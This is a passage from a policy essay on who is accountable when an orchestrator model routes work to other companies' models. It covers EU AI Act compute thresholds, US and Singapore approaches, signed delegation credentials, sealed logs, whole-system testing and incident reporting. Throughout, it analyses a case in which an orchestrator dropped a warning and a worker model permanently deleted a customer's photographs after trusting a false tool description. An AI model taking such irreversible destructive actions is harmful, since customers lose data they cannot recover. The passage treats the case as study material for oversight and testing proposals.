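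This loophole is smaller than it looks, because most of the system's ability comes from the worker models. If a worker is above the threshold, its developer has to test it and reduce its risks. But the Act counts the computation used to train each model and has no obvious way to add up the total for a pool. Jones and colleagues' experiments showed that two models can do together what neither does alone, and no developer in such a pool has a clear duty to test for that.

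A pool containing only models below the threshold would leave a larger gap. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so the same formula gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, and it can consider, among other criteria, which tools the model has access to. It could use this power to designate a powerful orchestrator, but only after learning what the orchestrator's pool could do.

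The rule for modified models has a similar limitation. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. For Qwen3-8B, that threshold is about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. ToolOrchestra's training used 16 GPUs, which would need nearly three years to reach that figure if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

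Training an orchestrator would therefore rarely create new duties under this rule. Replacing all the workers in its pool requires no training, but may change what the system can do far more than fine-tuning would. A threshold based on training computation doesn't cover such a change, whereas a duty to retest the system after a major change to its pool would.

### Approaches in the United States and Singapore

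The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This is simplest to apply when one model acts alone. In the photo example, one developer's model planned the workflow and another's deleted the files, so a court would have to decide whose action caused the loss, or whether both developers should pay. A final version could settle this by making an orchestrator's developer responsible for the workflows the orchestrator plans, and letting that developer recover money from a worker's developer if the worker was at fault.

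Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit what their agents can do before deploying them, keep people accountable and divide responsibilities clearly among everyone involved, including outside suppliers. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The photo company would have avoided its loss by following this advice, provided it recognised that the deletion was permanent. But the framework can't make a supplier disclose its logs, and it gives the customer no new right to compensation.

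### Identifiers and delegation records

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes giving each agent a digital identity linked to a responsible human owner, who signs a credential stating what the agent may do and for how long. In its example, Alice authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. The permission then expires, and Alice can cancel it earlier if the agent misbehaves.

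A signed record would settle some disputes easily. If the agent traded $80,000, the record would show that Alice hadn't authorised that much. If a service checked the credential before every trade, it could also block trades over her limit. But an identifier for Fugu as a whole would identify only Sakana AI or its customer. To identify the workers, the orchestrator would have to issue another credential for each step, with permissions no wider than its own.

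Even a full set of credentials wouldn't have saved the photographs. If the customer had authorised only deletions that they could reverse within 30 days, the call would still have looked valid, because the tool's description said its deletions met that condition. The credentials would later have been useful evidence against the tool's owner, but they wouldn't have shown that the orchestrator had left out a warning. Besides credentials, which record who authorised an action, an investigator needs a log of the messages to help explain why the system took it.

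Sakana AI has a commercial reason to keep its routing secret, but it could keep a record without publishing it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could confirm how work is progressing without handing over raw logs. Similarly, an orchestrator's maker could give each customer a reference number and keep a sealed record of the models, instructions and calls behind each request. The maker would open the record to an investigator only after a serious loss. This would protect trade secrets reasonably well, although someone would have to pay for storage and decide how long to keep private data.

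### Testing whole systems and reporting incidents

Identifiers and records help mainly after a loss, whereas testing the complete system might have prevented this one. A tester could plant a warning in one worker's output and check whether it reached the worker about to act. Testing each model separately would miss the problem, because each worker behaved sensibly given what it received. The orchestrator's maker is the obvious party to test the complete system, since it controls the pool and can see the messages. The deployer should then test the product with its own tools and permissions.

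Frequent changes make safety testing of the combined system expensive. Sakana AI spends two weeks on training and evaluation after a new frontier model comes out, and it could include safety tests in that work. If it published the results for each version, customers could see whether an update had made anything worse. The companies that provide the worker models could help enforce testing. Anthropic forbids customers to resell its services without approval, so it could make approval conditional on tests of the combined system. But a provider might also use this power to keep out competitors, which is a reason for regulators to set the standard instead.

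The company with a duty to report an incident may not know that it happened. The third worker's provider would see only a successful call. The photo company would learn of the loss from its customer but wouldn't know which model to report. Sakana AI's terms could also keep details from the public, because they require confidential individual arbitration for disputes with customers outside Japan. With a shared reference number, the deployer could report a loss to the orchestrator's maker, which could pass the report on to the right provider.

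Researchers could test whether these records are worth keeping. They would build an orchestrated system with a separate party in each role and plant failures with known causes, such as a false tool description, a missing warning or a careless worker. Groups of investigators would then try to identify the party at fault. One group would have only the deployer's own records, as a Fugu customer does today. The other groups would also receive signed delegation records, the orchestrator's messages, or both. If investigators could assign most failures correctly from the delegation records without the messages, companies could keep their messages private. If investigators succeeded only with the messages, a law that required identifiers but let companies withhold or delete their logs would still leave deployers paying for failures they couldn't explain.
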